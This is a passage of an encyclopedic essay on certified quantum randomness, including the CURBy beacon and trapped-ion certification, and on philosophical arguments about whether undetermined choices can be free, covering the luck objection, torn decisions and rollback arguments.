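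The proof assumes that quantum mechanics is correct, that the ions do not interact during a measurement, and that the settings are random and independent of the devices. It does not assume that the devices behave the same way every time. Only the separate chambers kept the ions from interacting, so the 42 bits would not satisfy a buyer who suspected sabotage. Choosing the settings also used about 6,000 random bits. Some random input is unavoidable, because a maker who knew the settings in advance could store suitable answers in the devices. But over a long enough series of measurements, a device can use one combination of settings almost all the time and produce far more randomness than it consumes.

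Later experiments closed the loophole left by the ion experiment. *Experimentally Generated Randomness Certified by the Impossibility of Superluminal Signals* (2018) reports 1,024 bits generated from entangled photons, with a distribution uniform to within one part in a trillion.

#### A public beacon

NIST and the University of Colorado now run a public randomness beacon, called CURBy, on the same principle. Kavuri and colleagues describe its first 40 days, from October to December 2023. A crystal sends photons to two stations 110 metres apart, which measure them so quickly that no light signal could carry one station's setting to the other before that station finishes measuring. The equipment runs 250,000 trials a second. From each minute's 15 million trials, computers try to certify 820 bits of min-entropy and extract 512 final bits. They succeeded in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts, and software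 errors caused most of the failures.

The photons give only about one bit of randomness per 3,300 attempts, and accumulating the 820 bits took about 11 seconds on average. Most attempts register nothing, so the raw record is highly biased. Even the entangled state has unequal amplitudes by design, 0.383 for two horizontal photons and 0.924 for two vertical ones. By the Born rule, both photons would pass horizontal polarisers only 15 percent of the time.

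Users also have to trust that nobody tampered with the numbers afterwards. NIST therefore runs the Bell test, the university analyses it, and an outside service provides another random input. Each publishes its steps in linked records that none could alter without the others noticing.

#### From biased records to uniform bits

Von Neumann's method of comparing pairs of tosses needs independent tosses with constant odds, but an untrusted device may violate either condition. Engineers instead use a randomness extractor, which needs only a short random string, called the seed, and a lower bound on the min-entropy of the whole record.

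A common kind of randomness extractor uses the seed to select a set of positions in the raw record for each output bit. The output is 1 if those positions hold an odd number of 1s, and 0 if they hold an even number. This reduces bias quickly. If a coin lands heads 90 percent of the time, the number of tails is even in 55.4 percent of series of ten tosses, but in only 50.0007 percent of series of fifty. Choosing the positions at random protects against patterns that a fixed choice might match.

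The output must be shorter than the min-entropy. The beacon reduces 820 bits to 512, so that the product of the chance of success and the remaining deviation from uniformity is at most 2<sup>−64</sup>. The seed can be public, but it must be independent of the raw record, so NIST publishes a digital fingerprint of its data before the outside service releases the seed.

#### Certification by a quantum computer

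A buyer with no access to a Bell test can instead use the method in *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor* (Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues, 2025). The team sent randomly generated quantum programs over the internet to a 56-qubit Quantinuum machine. Each program produces a 56-bit string with its own complicated odds. The Frontier supercomputer would need about 100 seconds to simulate one program, but the machine returned each answer in 2.15 seconds on average. The team collected 30,010 strings and checked 1,522 of them on supercomputers. Strings with exactly the right odds score about 1 on their test, and unrelated strings score about 0. The machine scored 0.32, above the pass mark of 0.3.

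A dishonest operator could have roughly simulated some programs and predicted their output strings. Liu and colleagues calculate that at least 1,297 strings must still have come from a quantum computer, which gives 71,313 bits of min-entropy. An extractor of the odd-and-even kind turned the strings into 71,273 nearly uniform bits. The team needed only 32 random bits to generate the programs.

This guarantee is weaker than that of a Bell test. It holds, with an error of one in a million, against an operator who has four times Frontier's computing power and uses the best known simulation methods. It shrinks to roughly nothing against an operator with six times Frontier's power. A much faster method of approximate simulation could also undermine it, though Liu and colleagues think they could respond by changing the programs.

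#### Unpredictable but perhaps determined

*Randomness in Quantum Mechanics* (2016) says that a Bell test certifies "true" randomness, which has no deterministic classical counterpart. That is correct if "classical" means local. But a Bohmian can accept every certificate, because Bohmian mechanics predicts the same values of *I*, and nobody in a Bohmian world could know the particle positions well enough to predict the bits better than the formula allows. A Bell test therefore certifies that the bits were unpredictable to any outsider. The conclusion that they were also undetermined requires assuming that there is no faster-than-light influence even at a hidden level, that each measurement has one result, and that the settings were independent.

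### The free will theorem

The mathematicians John Conway and Simon Kochen tried to reach a stronger conclusion with their "free will theorem", published in 2006 and strengthened in 2009. They claimed that if experimenters' choices of measurement are free, meaning only that the past does not determine them, then the particles' responses are free in the same sense.

Their argument uses spin-1 particles. According to quantum mechanics, if someone measures the square of such a particle's spin along three perpendicular directions, two results are always 1 and one is 0. In a suitable entangled pair, both particles always give the same result for the same direction.

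1. Suppose that the past fixes how each particle would respond to every possible measurement.
2. No influence travels faster than light, so one particle's response cannot depend on the directions chosen for its distant partner.
3. Because the partner would give the same result for any direction they share, the result for that direction cannot depend on the other two directions in the trio.
4. Each particle therefore has a fixed 0 or 1 for every direction, with exactly one 0 in each perpendicular trio.
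5. Kochen and Ernst Specker had proved in 1967 that no such assignment exists, and a set of 33 directions is enough to show it.

So the past does not fix the responses if it does not fix the experimenters' choices either. Bell's theorem gives much the same result under similar assumptions. Landsman notes that the newer proof requires perfect agreement between the particles, which real equipment never quite achieves, whereas Bell's limit tolerates some error.

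Conway and Kochen also claimed that adding randomness to a theory does not escape the theorem. Suppose that each response is partly decided by chance, as if by dice rolled during the experiment. One could instead roll the dice beforehand and store the results in a list without changing the odds. The list would then be part of the past, and the theorem rules out responses that the past fixes. They concluded that the responses are not merely random, and that collapse theories could not be made compatible with relativity.

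Goldstein, Zanghì, Daniel Tausk and Roderich Tumulka objected in 2010 that the list adds a hidden assumption. Storing the numbers in advance changes nothing if each side has its own dice, as in the argument that separate dice cannot beat Bell's limit. But a collapse theory gives a joint probability for the pair of results, which depends on the directions chosen on both sides. A list can reproduce those probabilities only if the response on one side depends on the direction chosen on the other. Unlike the list, the collapse theory contains no stored answers that a distant choice could influence, so refuting the list does not refute the theory. In 2006 Tumulka had published a collapse theory that is compatible with relativity, at least for particles that do not interact. The objection seems right, because the theorem excludes local preset answers, including those drawn from a list of random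 numbers, but not undetermined results with joint probabilities.

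## The argument that an undetermined action is only a random one

Conway and Kochen wanted to call the particles' responses free rather than merely random. Many philosophers doubt that an undetermined event can be free in any sense that matters, because it would be a kind of accident. The doubt goes back at least to the Epicureans, who thought that atoms falling through the void sometimes swerve at random and that this makes room for free will. In *Free Will*, Pereboom repeats the question traditionally put to them, whether a person controls how and when an atom swerves. David Hume argued in 1739 that if nothing about a person determines an action, the action is too loosely connected with the person for anyone to hold them responsible for it.

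Together with the worry that determinism rules out freedom, this gives a dilemma.

1. Every action is either determined or undetermined.
2. A determined action is not free, because the person could not have done anything else.
3. An undetermined action is random.
4. A random action is not under the person's control, and so is not free.

If all four statements are true, nobody ever acts freely. Compatibilists reject the claim that determined actions are unfree. Libertarians accept it, so they have to find a fault in the argument's claims about undetermined actions. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen cannot find one but still believes in free will, so he concludes that it is a mystery. Shabo's *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery* defends that conclusion.

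*Free will is compatible with randomness* (Calude, Kroon and Poznanovic, 2016) collects several statements of the argument. A. J. Ayer wrote in 1954 that nobody could reasonably hold a person responsible for a choice that was "merely a matter of chance". Robert Nozick wrote in 1981 that if our actions were random, like the moment when a uranium-238 atom decays, each of us would be only "an arena, a place where things happen".

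Nozick's comparison cannot depend on even odds. A uranium-238 atom has about one chance in 6.4 billion of decaying in a given year, so anyone who predicts that it will survive the year is almost certain to be right. Nozick must have been bothered that nothing determines when the decay happens.

### What "random" adds to "undetermined"

Suppose that Tom asks his friend Ruth to help him move house, and that she has a 99 percent chance of agreeing. The complete state of the world when he asks, together with the laws, allows both a yes and a no. (Whether choices have such probabilities at all is a further question.)

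Ruth's yes is then undetermined, but yes and no are not equally likely. A record of a thousand such requests would contain about ten refusals, and someone could compress it to under a tenth of its length. The record might have even more order if she tends to refuse when she is tired. She also acts for reasons. She helps because Tom is her friend and helped her last year, and if she refuses, she will probably have a reason for that too, such as wanting a quiet weekend.

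Eagle makes a similar point in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. People are not perfectly predictable, and apparently no exact laws of psychology govern what they do, but he thinks it would be wrong to say they act randomly.

Eagle's 2005 definition of randomness helps to explain why. Under this definition, an event is random if the best available theory gives it the same probability whether or not one takes the present state into account. Nothing physicists could learn about a uranium-238 atom in its ordinary state would change its odds of decaying this year. But learning that the person asking Ruth for help is Tom, who helped her last year, makes her much more likely to help than if a stranger had asked. Her help is therefore not random by this definition, even if it is undetermined.

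Eagle also discusses an amateur playing chess against a much stronger opponent, whose moves the amateur can rarely predict. The moves are still not random, because the amateur knows that the opponent is following a plan, and better players could predict some of them. The amateur can also study the game afterwards, work out the strategy and predict more of the moves next time, whereas studying the tosses of a fair coin would not make later tosses any easier to predict.

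Laura Ekstrom objected that van Inwagen's version of the dilemma uses "chance" in two senses. In one sense, an event happens by chance if its probability was less than 1, given everything earlier and the laws. Every undetermined action with a probability happens by chance in this sense, but it doesn't follow that the person lacked control. In the other sense, an event happens by chance if nobody intended it. People do lack control over such events, but an undetermined action can be intended. The argument therefore requires one meaning in its third statement and the other in its fourth.

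The objection works against the argument as Ayer worded it. Shabo replies that the worry doesn't depend on the words "chance" and "random". One can instead ask what makes an undetermined choice different from the result of a machine that everyone agrees nobody controls.

### Variable behaviour in fruit flies

Biologists have measured how much behaviour can vary and still have a pattern. In *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007) glued fruit flies to small hooks and let each one fly in place for half an hour inside an evenly lit drum. An instrument recorded how hard each fly tried to turn. Thirteen flies saw only a blank white wall. Another thirteen saw a stripe, and a third group of thirteen saw a pattern of dashes. The stripe and the dashes moved as the flies tried to turn.

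The flies facing the blank wall made sudden sharp turns even though nothing around them changed. If simple noise in the brain caused these turns, they should have been equally likely in every second, like the clicks of a Geiger counter, but there were too many long waits for that. A more complicated random process, in which the chance per second itself drifts at random, produced enough long waits. Shuffling the order of the waits made little difference to the output of this process, but it destroyed a pattern in the flies' records, so the timing of a fly's turns depended on its earlier turns.

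They also fitted mathematical models to one part of each record to forecast the rest. Nonlinear models, in which small differences can have large effects, did better than linear ones. For the waits between turns, the improvement was slight and the forecasts were poor, but forecasts of the turning force were much better. Maye and colleagues concluded that the variety comes mainly from unstable circuits in the brain, with some noise added.

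They describe the result as evidence against "behavioral determinism", by which they mean the view that a fly's surroundings fix what it does. But they say the underlying process may well be deterministic, as the bounces of a die are if Newton's laws hold. The experiment therefore leaves open whether a fly's turns are undetermined. It does show that behaviour can vary in constant surroundings without being mere noise, though the sample was small and a fly on a hook is in an unusual situation.

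Flies also make choices with uneven odds. In *Collective action or individual choice* (Steymans, Pujol-Lereis and colleagues, 2021), about 70 percent of flies given a choice between a bright and a dark passage went into the light. The biologist Seymour Benzer had earlier separated the flies that ran towards a light from those that did not, tested each group again, and found that the same percentage of each ran towards it as in the first test. *Predictable or Not?* takes this to suggest that each fly has some freedom, because if genes and surroundings had fixed their choices, the flies should have made the same choices again.

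Benzer's result shows that the flies were not of two fixed types, one that always runs and one that never does. It does not show that their choices were undetermined, because a fly's internal state can change between tests and may have determined each choice. Similarly, about 27 in a hundred dice with two weighted corners will land on a given heavy face. If someone rolls those 27 again, about 27 percent will land on it again, even if Newton's laws determine every roll.

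Brembs (2010), in *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait*, argues that an animal that varies its behaviour is harder for predators and competitors to anticipate, and may find food that a rigid routine would miss. A deterministic brain could provide these advantages, because they require only that other animals cannot predict the animal's behaviour.

### Whether uneven odds give control

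Ruth's odds of 99 to 1 favour what she has most reason to do, but uneven odds are not enough to put her in control. A loaded die also favours some faces, and it neither controls nor chooses how it lands.

Shabo makes the point with a machine called the Randomizer, which uses quantum events to light either a red or a white lamp. When a woman called Clara turns the key, it is up to her that a lamp lights, but not which one. The odds are even, but Shabo thinks the point holds for other odds too. If the machine were set to light the red lamp 99 times in 100, Clara could be confident of red, but which lamp lit would be no more up to her than before.

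Whoever set the odds would have some control, however, just as a cheat does by loading a die. Shabo leaves this influence aside and considers only the outcome once the odds are in place. The influence matters in Ruth's case because people can partly shape their own odds. If she has made a habit of keeping her word, and so raised the probability that she will help from 80 to 99 percent, she deserves some credit for the increase. A sceptic will ask whether her earlier choices to build the habit were determined or undetermined, and the same dilemma then applies to those choices.

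#### The luck objection

In *Free Will and Luck* (2006), the philosopher Alfred Mele develops the objection that whatever a person's reasons leave open is a matter of luck. Suppose that Ruth agrees to help. Since her choice is undetermined, there is a possible world with the same laws and exactly the same past in which she refuses. Up to the moment of choice, she has the same character in both worlds and has thought equally hard about the request. Nothing about her explains why she agrees in one world and refuses in the other, so the difference seems to be just luck. (Van Inwagen makes a similar point by imagining that the world is rewound and replayed many times.)

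Her reasons explain why she was likely to agree and, if she does agree, why she did. Calling her help lucky would be as odd as calling a good fielder's easy catch lucky. The objection is stronger when she refuses. Her reasons for refusing may make the refusal understandable, but she had the same reasons in the world where she agreed. If Tom blames her, he blames her for something that a person exactly like her, with the same thoughts, would do only once in 100 times.

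Ekstrom doubts that a free choice needs an explanation of why the person did one thing rather than the other. She may be right, because people often accept an explanation that does not rule out every alternative. Smoking can explain a person's lung cancer, for example, even though most smokers never get the disease. But the objection requires only that Ruth's reasons do not settle what she does, and acting for a reason is not the same as controlling which reason one acts on.

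#### The disappearing agent

Pereboom's objection to event-causal libertarianism concerns what causes an action. On that view, only events cause actions, and a person's causing an action consists of events such as her wanting or believing something. Pereboom imagines someone whose moral and self-interested motives favour opposite decisions with about equal strength.

1. The earlier events that involve the person, such as her wants and beliefs, make the two decisions about equally probable.
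2. These events therefore do not settle which decision she makes.
3. On this view nothing except events can cause a decision, so nothing else about her settles it either.
4. To be responsible for the decision, in the sense of deserving blame or praise for it, she has to settle which one she makes.
5. She is therefore not responsible for it.

The agent "disappears" at the point where something has to settle the decision. Some libertarians reply with agent causation, the view that a person can cause a decision directly and not through events in her mind. They deny the third step, but then have to explain what this kind of causing is and how it fits with physics.

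The argument also applies when the odds are uneven, because even at 99 to 1 Ruth's reasons do not completely settle her choice. A libertarian could raise the odds further, but then indeterminism makes less and less difference. Pereboom remarks that if all our actions were 99.9 percent probable given what came before, we would technically be undetermined, but this would make no practical difference. In *Libertarianism* (2023), Balaguer describes people whose desires fix their choices with a probability of at least 0.9999999, and agrees that this is not the freedom libertarians want. If such people make their own choices, they do so despite the indeterminism. Bringing the odds closer to certainty therefore reduces the luck, but it also removes the reason for wanting undetermined choices.

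### Torn decisions

Some libertarians therefore concentrate on choices in which the person's reasons are evenly balanced. Robert Kane gives the example of a businesswoman who is hurrying to an important meeting when she sees someone being attacked. She wants both to stop and help and to go on. In Kane's account, she tries to make both choices at once, and because of indeterminism in her brain, either effort may fail. Whichever succeeds, she has done something she was trying to do and had reasons for. Kane compares her to a man who hits a glass table, trying to break it, when it is undetermined whether the blow will be strong enough. If the table breaks, the man is responsible, even though the blow might have failed.

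The comparison shows that an undetermined result can be somebody's doing. But the man was trying to do only one thing, while the businesswoman made two opposite efforts, so it is still unclear whether she controlled which one succeeded.

Balaguer's account relies on torn decisions and does not need double efforts. He defines a torn decision as one in which someone has reasons for several options, feels unable to say which is best, and decides while still feeling torn. People make such decisions several times a day, for example about whether to have eggs or cereal, and sometimes about a job offer in a city they dislike. In Balaguer's example, Ralph orders chocolate pie when he could have had apple. Suppose that each had a probability of about one half at the moment of choice, and that nothing apart from Ralph's conscious reasons and thoughts significantly influenced which he chose.

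Balaguer argues that Ralph then controlled his choice. It was conscious and intentional, it came from his own reasons, and nothing made him choose chocolate. Indeterminism does not create this control, but it rules out something that would destroy it, such as an unconscious compulsion. If a compulsion had shifted the odds to 0.8 and 0.2, Balaguer would call the choice only partly free. So in a torn decision, uneven odds are a sign of *less* control. (Ruth's case is different, because her conscious reasons are what make her odds uneven, and Balaguer allows that choices of this kind may be free too.)

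One might object that quantum events in Ralph's brain, not Ralph, settled which pie he ordered. Balaguer replies that Ralph's decision consists of events in his brain, which consist of quantum events. If earlier quantum events had settled the matter, his choice would not have. But the choice was undetermined until it happened, so the quantum events that settled it were parts of the choice.

This is a good answer to the idea that some outside accident chose for Ralph, but it less clearly shows that he was in control. Nothing outside a uranium atom triggers its decay either, and the decay consists of events in the atom, yet nobody thinks the atom controls when it decays. Ralph differs from the atom because he chooses consciously and for reasons, but that would also be true if he had ordered apple, so it does not explain how ordering chocolate was up to him.

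Shabo strengthens the point by imagining that scientists have secretly put a small device in Clara's head. When it works, it scrambles her thinking just before a decision and leaves her equally likely to go either way. When it fails, her own deliberation happens to leave her with the same odds. If the device worked, most people would say that the choice was not up to her. If it failed, she at least made up her own mind, but Shabo argues that she still had no power over which way she decided.

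Pereboom similarly objects that control requires Ralph to cause the choice of chocolate over apple. Balaguer answers that there may be more than one kind of control. His account provides one that does not require agent causation, and he thinks it is worth wanting even if it is not the only kind people care about. Whether it is enough for "real" moral responsibility depends, in his view, on what ordinary people mean by the phrase. His reply gives up trying to show that Ralph has every kind of control the objection demands. That may be reasonable when the choice is between pies, but Kane's businesswoman would be held responsible for leaving someone to be attacked.

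Even if Balaguer is right about control, nobody knows whether torn decisions are undetermined in the way he describes. He sees no good argument that people have this kind of freedom, and thinks that feeling free is no evidence of it. Pereboom adds that undetermined events among particles might average out before they affect a nerve cell. Something in the brain would have to amplify them, as a Geiger counter turns a single decay into a click. The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff have suggested that tiny tubes inside nerve cells do this, but the idea remains speculative.

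### Models in which chance proposes and the person selects

A two-stage model puts the indeterminism before the choice itself. Chance first influences which thoughts come to mind. The person then weighs those thoughts and chooses according to their own values, and this second stage may be fully determined. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described such a model in 1978 and named it after the poet Paul Valéry, who had said that invention takes two, one to make up combinations and another to choose among them.

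Suppose that Ruth will help Tom if she remembers last year's favour, and that she has a 99 percent chance of remembering it in time. Her choice is undetermined when Tom asks, because whether she will remember the favour isn't settled. But once she has remembered it or failed to, she chooses for her own reasons, and that step is not random. Evolution is comparable, in that random mutation comes first and selection second.

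The model is a good answer to the claim that nobody can control an action with an undetermined history. If weighing one's thoughts and acting on the result is control, Ruth has as much of it as she would in a deterministic world. But a libertarian wants more than that. Ruth has no control over whether the memory comes to mind, and once it has, she can do only one thing. If she forgets and refuses, her bad luck occurred a few seconds earlier than in Mele's version. A pseudorandom generator in the brain could supply the thoughts just as well, so the model doesn't really need undetermined events. Balaguer says that Dennett and Mele both developed views of this kind, but that as far as he knows nobody has endorsed one.

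### Randomness as a property of the record

Calude and colleagues respond to the dilemma by arguing that "random" should describe a record of outcomes, as in Kolmogorov's definition, and not the process that produced them. On this view, neither indeterminism nor randomness implies the other. Nondeterministic computing machines, for example, need no randomness. Conversely, the number Omega has binary digits that pass every test of randomness a computer could carry out, although the choice of a particular computer fixes every digit. They add that no record is perfectly random, because every long enough sequence must contain some regularities. Since there are only degrees of randomness, they reject any argument that depends on "pure" or "true" randomness.

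They then define a free choice as one in which at least two options are possible and the person has full control over which to take. Someone can intentionally toss a coin, for example, but cannot intentionally get heads, and so cannot freely choose heads. To see whether randomness interferes with control, they imagine a person who has to choose between 0 and 1 and has a device that produces random digits. There are four ways to use it:

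- The person looks at the digit and ignores it.
- The person treats the digit as advice, and then decides.
- The person lets the digit decide whether to choose personally or to leave the choice to a further digit.
- The person simply does what the digit says.

A person gives up control only by leaving the decision to the device. Calude and colleagues point out that leaving it to a friend would have the same effect, so in their view the randomness does not cause the loss of control.

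Calude and colleagues are right that a patternless record is no threat to freedom. If Ruth's lunches over a year form a list with no pattern, she may still have controlled every one of them. But Ayer and Nozick worried about whether anything settles a single choice, and a definition that applies only to records cannot address this. Every long sequence contains regularities, but this does not show that every event is determined. Calude and colleagues set aside the idea of a random process partly because they doubt that single events have objective chances. They concede that if single events do have them, chance seems to put a choice beyond the person's control just as determinism does. Their device is also always separate from the person who consults it, whereas the luck objection concerns indeterminism in the act of deciding. They include the person's full control in their definition of a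 free choice, and they acknowledge that they have not shown that anyone can have it.

### The compatibilist answer

Compatibilists can accept the dilemma's claims about undetermined actions because they think determined actions can be free. R. E. Hobart took this position in 1934 in *Free Will as Involving Determinism and Inconceivable Without It*, arguing that an action is mine because it comes from my character and wishes. In his view, to the extent that an action is undetermined, it is as if my legs suddenly carried me somewhere I did not want to go. J. L. Mackie proposed in 1977 that people are responsible for all and only their intentional actions. Determinism is not part of this rule, so a determined action can satisfy it.

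Ruth's case supports Hobart up to a point. If her loyalty made it certain that she would help Tom, few people would think her less free than when she had a one percent chance of letting him down. But it is hard to say the same if her loyalty came from causes that existed before she was born. If those causes and the laws of nature already fixed that she would help, it is not clear in what sense she could have refused. Calude and colleagues think compatibilists owe an explanation of this, although many compatibilists reply that responsibility does not require the ability to do otherwise.

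Hobart went further than a compatibilist needs to. According to Pereboom, compatibilists typically hold that free will can also exist in an undetermined world, as long as the indeterminism does not interfere with control. On that view, Ruth's one percent chance of refusing makes her slightly less reliable but does not make her help unfree.

### "Undetermined, so free" and "predictable, so determined"

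Some people take a lack of determinism as proof of freedom, the opposite of the dilemma's conclusion. Balaguer imagines Martians controlling all of someone's decisions remotely, with some undetermined steps between their signals and the decisions. These decisions would be undetermined, but nobody would call them free. Every libertarian account therefore has to add something to indeterminism, such as acting for one's own reasons, and the luck objection is that the addition may not be enough.

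Predicting an action correctly also does not show that it was determined. Tom can be 99 percent confident that Ruth will help even though her choice is undetermined. *Predictive Evidence and Unpredictable Freedom* argues that free conduct must be unpredictable, and that this is why criminal courts should exclude evidence that merely predicts what a defendant would do. There may be good reasons to exclude such evidence, but this one seems to set too strict a condition on freedom, because it implies that Ruth becomes less free as she becomes more dependable, even if she could still refuse every time.

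A good prediction shows that any indeterminism had little effect on the outcome. Pereboom notes that engineers can ignore quantum mechanics when they design bridges, even if the behaviour of every particle in the steel is undetermined, because the undetermined events are so numerous that they practically cancel out. He thinks the same may be true of the brain.

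## Whether undetermined choices have odds

Even if Ruth's choice is undetermined, she may well have a 99 percent chance of helping Tom. Or the laws and the state of the world might leave her choice open without giving it any probability, as Newton's laws do for the mass on Norton's dome. Furlong (2017) observes in *Libertarianism, the Rollback Argument, and the Objective Probability of Free Choices* that philosophers widely assume undetermined choices have odds. Van Inwagen gave the best-known argument for that assumption and used that argument to show how hard free will is to explain.

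### Replaying Alice's choice

In 2000, van Inwagen imagined a woman called Alice making an undetermined decision about whether to lie. Once she has decided, God returns the universe to exactly its state a minute earlier and lets it run again, and he does this a thousand times. Alice lies in some replays and tells the truth in others, and van Inwagen thought that the share of lies would almost certainly settle at some value.

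In his own example, Alice lied in about half of the replays. Buchak's *Free Acts and Chance* retells the story with 35 lies in the first 100 replays, 326 in 1,000 and 3,076 in 10,000, so the share of lies seems to be settling near 0.3. An observer would conclude that Alice has a 30 percent chance of lying in the next replay. Every replay starts from the same state as the original choice, so the original choice must have had the same odds, even if God never replayed anything. Whatever went on in Alice's mind, her choice then looks like the toss of a coin that lands heads three times in ten.

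Buchak breaks the argument into steps:

1. If Alice's choice is undetermined, then the more often God replayed it, the more likely it would be that the share of lies was settling on some number.
2. If the share would settle on a number, then that number was Alice's chance of lying.
3. So if her choice is undetermined, she had a definite chance of lying.
4. An act that has a definite chance beforehand is not free.
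5. So if her choice is undetermined, it is not free.

Most critics have attacked step 4. Buchak is willing to grant it, and she accepts step 2 because, if the share settled, a chance would be the best explanation. She objects that nobody has given a good reason for step 1.

Van Inwagen seems to rely on the law of large numbers. Under that law, if independent trials each have the same probability *p* of success, the share of successes becomes more likely to be close to *p* as the number of trials grows. This is why we can estimate a coin's bias from its long-run share of heads. But the law applies only to trials that have a probability, and the argument was meant to establish that Alice's choice has one.

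Without that assumption, nothing in the story rules out a series in which Alice lies once, tells the truth 9 times, lies 90 times, tells the truth 900 times, and so on:

| Replays so far | Lies so far | Share of lies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 100 | 91 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.1% |
| 10,000 | 9,091 | 90.9% |
| 100,000 | 9,091 | 9.1% |

The share swings forever between about 1/11 and 10/11. A coin would be extremely unlikely to behave like this because it has a probability of landing heads. But if Alice's choice has no probability, the series is neither likely nor unlikely. Buchak adds that nobody could run the test.

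The series looks contrived, and Alice cannot be counting, since each replay erases her memory of the last. Van Inwagen could also appeal to a theorem that the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s. It shows that if an observer thinks every ordering of the same results is equally probable, so that "lie, truth, truth" is exactly as probable as "truth, lie, truth", and this holds however long the series, then the observer must be certain that the share will settle. Since all the replays start alike, it is natural to think that their order makes no difference.

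This is a reasonable argument for expecting the share to settle, but it concerns the observer's credences, not Alice's chances. De Finetti took his theorem to show that people can do without chances. An observer who suspects that Alice's choice has no odds may also decline to assign probabilities to whole series of her choices, in which case the theorem does not apply.

### A world with odds for everything

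*A New Role for Rollbacks* accepts Buchak's criticism and uses the replays for a different purpose. It distinguishes two kinds of undetermined world. In a thoroughly probabilistic world, whenever the complete state at one time leaves the future open, that state and the laws fix an exact probability for each possibility. In a partly lawless world, at least one event, such as the mass leaving Norton's dome, has no such probability.

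The paper's argument concerns thoroughly probabilistic worlds only. There, Alice has a definite chance of lying, say 0.3, and the law of large numbers applies to her replays. The probability that her share of lies falls outside the range from 0.28 to 0.32 shrinks quickly:

| Replays | Probability of a share outside 0.28 to 0.32 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 59% |
| 1,000 | 16% |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 80,000 |

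Alice can lie or tell the truth in any one replay. But the laws and the state of the world before her choice practically fix the share of lies over 10,000 replays, and she seems unable to change it. According to the argument, this creates a problem for the single choice.

1. In a thoroughly probabilistic world, every act has a definite chance.
2. If an act has a definite chance, then in a long enough series of replays the person could not make the overall share noticeably different.
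3. Free will requires the ability to act otherwise, in some suitably strong sense.
4. If a person had that ability in each single act, she would also have it for the series as a whole.
5. So nobody has free will in a thoroughly probabilistic world.

In support of step 4, the paper describes a designer who makes a digital picture by freely choosing the colour of each pixel. The picture is only the sum of those choices, so the designer could also have made one with far less blue. It would be strange if the designer could have changed any pixel but not the balance of colours.

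The philosopher Randolph Clarke has described a case that seems to refute step 4. Someone presses a red or a blue button a hundred times but has to finish with 60 reds and 40 blues. Each press can be free even though the totals are fixed. The paper replies that an outside rule fixes these totals, whereas nothing outside Alice's individual choices fixes her share of lies. It therefore restricts step 4 to series without outside constraints.

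Others doubt that replays are possible. Christopher Franklin objected that one world cannot have several futures, so if God turned back time, Alice would always choose the same way. Bernáth and Tőzsér (2020), in *Rolling Back the Rollback Argument*, answer that God could instead let Alice choose, erase her memory of the choice, and put every particle back where it was.

One might also object to step 2 because a share of 0.5 after 10,000 replays is extremely improbable but not impossible. *A New Role for Rollbacks* replies that some possibilities are so improbable that we can ignore them. For example, quantum mechanics gives a tiny probability to a table vanishing and reappearing elsewhere, and people ignore that possibility when they make plans.

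This reply seems too weak. If Alice's chance of lying is 0.3, any exact series of 10,000 choices with about 3,000 lies has a probability of roughly 1 in 2<sup>8800</sup>. Yet one such series will happen, and Alice will have made every choice in it. So a tiny probability alone does not show that something was beyond her power. A defender of the paper could answer that its argument concerns the share of lies and not the exact series, but would then need another reason why an improbable share is beyond her power when an equally improbable series is not.

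The comparison with the picture is also imperfect, because the designer can see the picture so far and add less blue, while Alice does not know that there are other replays. A designer who immediately forgot each pixel could not aim for a balance of colours either, but each choice of colour would be no less free. Still, the forgetful designer could produce an all-red picture by choosing red every time. Nothing except the odds would stop Alice from lying every time, so the argument depends on whether odds limit what a person can do.

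#### Odds that only describe

Carl Ginet denies that undetermined choices have odds that constrain them, if probabilities merely record how often things happen. If a 0.3 probability that Alice will lie only summarizes her choices, it depends on those choices. It cannot force her to lie in 30 percent of replays of the same situation, just as a cricketer's batting average cannot determine the next score.

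*A New Role for Rollbacks* concedes that its argument fails if laws that give odds only summarise events. Like Schaffer, it assumes that a chance is a tendency in the situation that helps to bring the outcome about. Bernáth and Tőzsér make the same concession about the original rollback argument. But the view that laws only summarise events is little help to libertarians, because it applies equally to deterministic laws, which would then not threaten freedom either. Libertarians who adopt it lose their main reason for requiring undetermined choices.

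### Agents who settle each choice themselves

Believers in agent causation say that Alice herself settles her choice. Some of them also accept that the choice has odds. The philosopher Timothy O'Connor gives the example of having a 0.8 chance of joining his students at the pub. He says that he can resist the inclination to go just as well as follow it, and that the number only predicts how often he would go if the same situation arose many times.

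Pereboom objects that this would require an enormous coincidence. Suppose that physics gives the particles in Alice's brain a 0.3 chance of moving in the way that amounts to lying. If she has a separate power to choose either way, there is no reason for her share of lies to be near 0.3 rather than 0.1 or 0.6. If all shares were equally likely, hers would fall between 0.28 and 0.32 only 4 times in 100. The probability that ten different choices would all match their physical odds this closely would be about one in 10<sup>14</sup>. Yet everybody's choices would have to match their physical odds if the laws of physics are to hold in human bodies.

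O'Connor can answer that the match is no coincidence, because the physical states that give rise to the odds also help make up Alice's power to choose. Baker (2017), in *Rejecting Pereboom's empirical objection to agent-causation*, also argues that the objection fails against the most plausible version of the view, which integrates the agent's power with other causes. On these accounts, the odds shape how the agent uses the power. It is then hard to explain what the agent adds beyond the odds.

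Bernáth and Tőzsér think the odds would explain nothing. If Alice settles whether she lies in each replay, she settles the whole series, and therefore the share of lies in it. Her choices then explain that share completely, and a chance of 0.3 adds nothing to the explanation.

They contrast this with two tosses of a fair coin, which can come out in four ways. Two of these give one head and one tail, so an even split is more likely than two heads. That explanation works only because chance, rather than a person, picks each result. They suggest that the only way to keep both the agent's control and the odds would be a law that corrects the share when it strays, for example by making Alice lie 500 times after she has told the truth 500 times. They expect nobody to find such a law attractive.

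They conclude that anyone who thinks people settle their own free choices should reject odds for those choices. *A New Role for Rollbacks* points out that this is good advice about what to believe in, but it does not show that odds and control exclude each other, because odds could exist without explaining anything.

The case against combining the two is weaker where the odds are supposed to influence the agent. Suppose Alice is slightly inclined to tell the truth, with odds of 51 to 49. Bernáth and Tőzsér say that an observer should then expect her to tell the truth in every replay of the choice, or expect nothing at all. But an observer who has a credence of 0.51 each time that she will tell the truth, and who treats the replays as independent, should expect her to do so in about 51 percent of them, as with rolls of a loaded die. Bernáth and Tőzsér would reply that only chance can justify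 that reasoning, but this assumes the point in dispute, because O'Connor denies it.

### Stronger reasons and better odds

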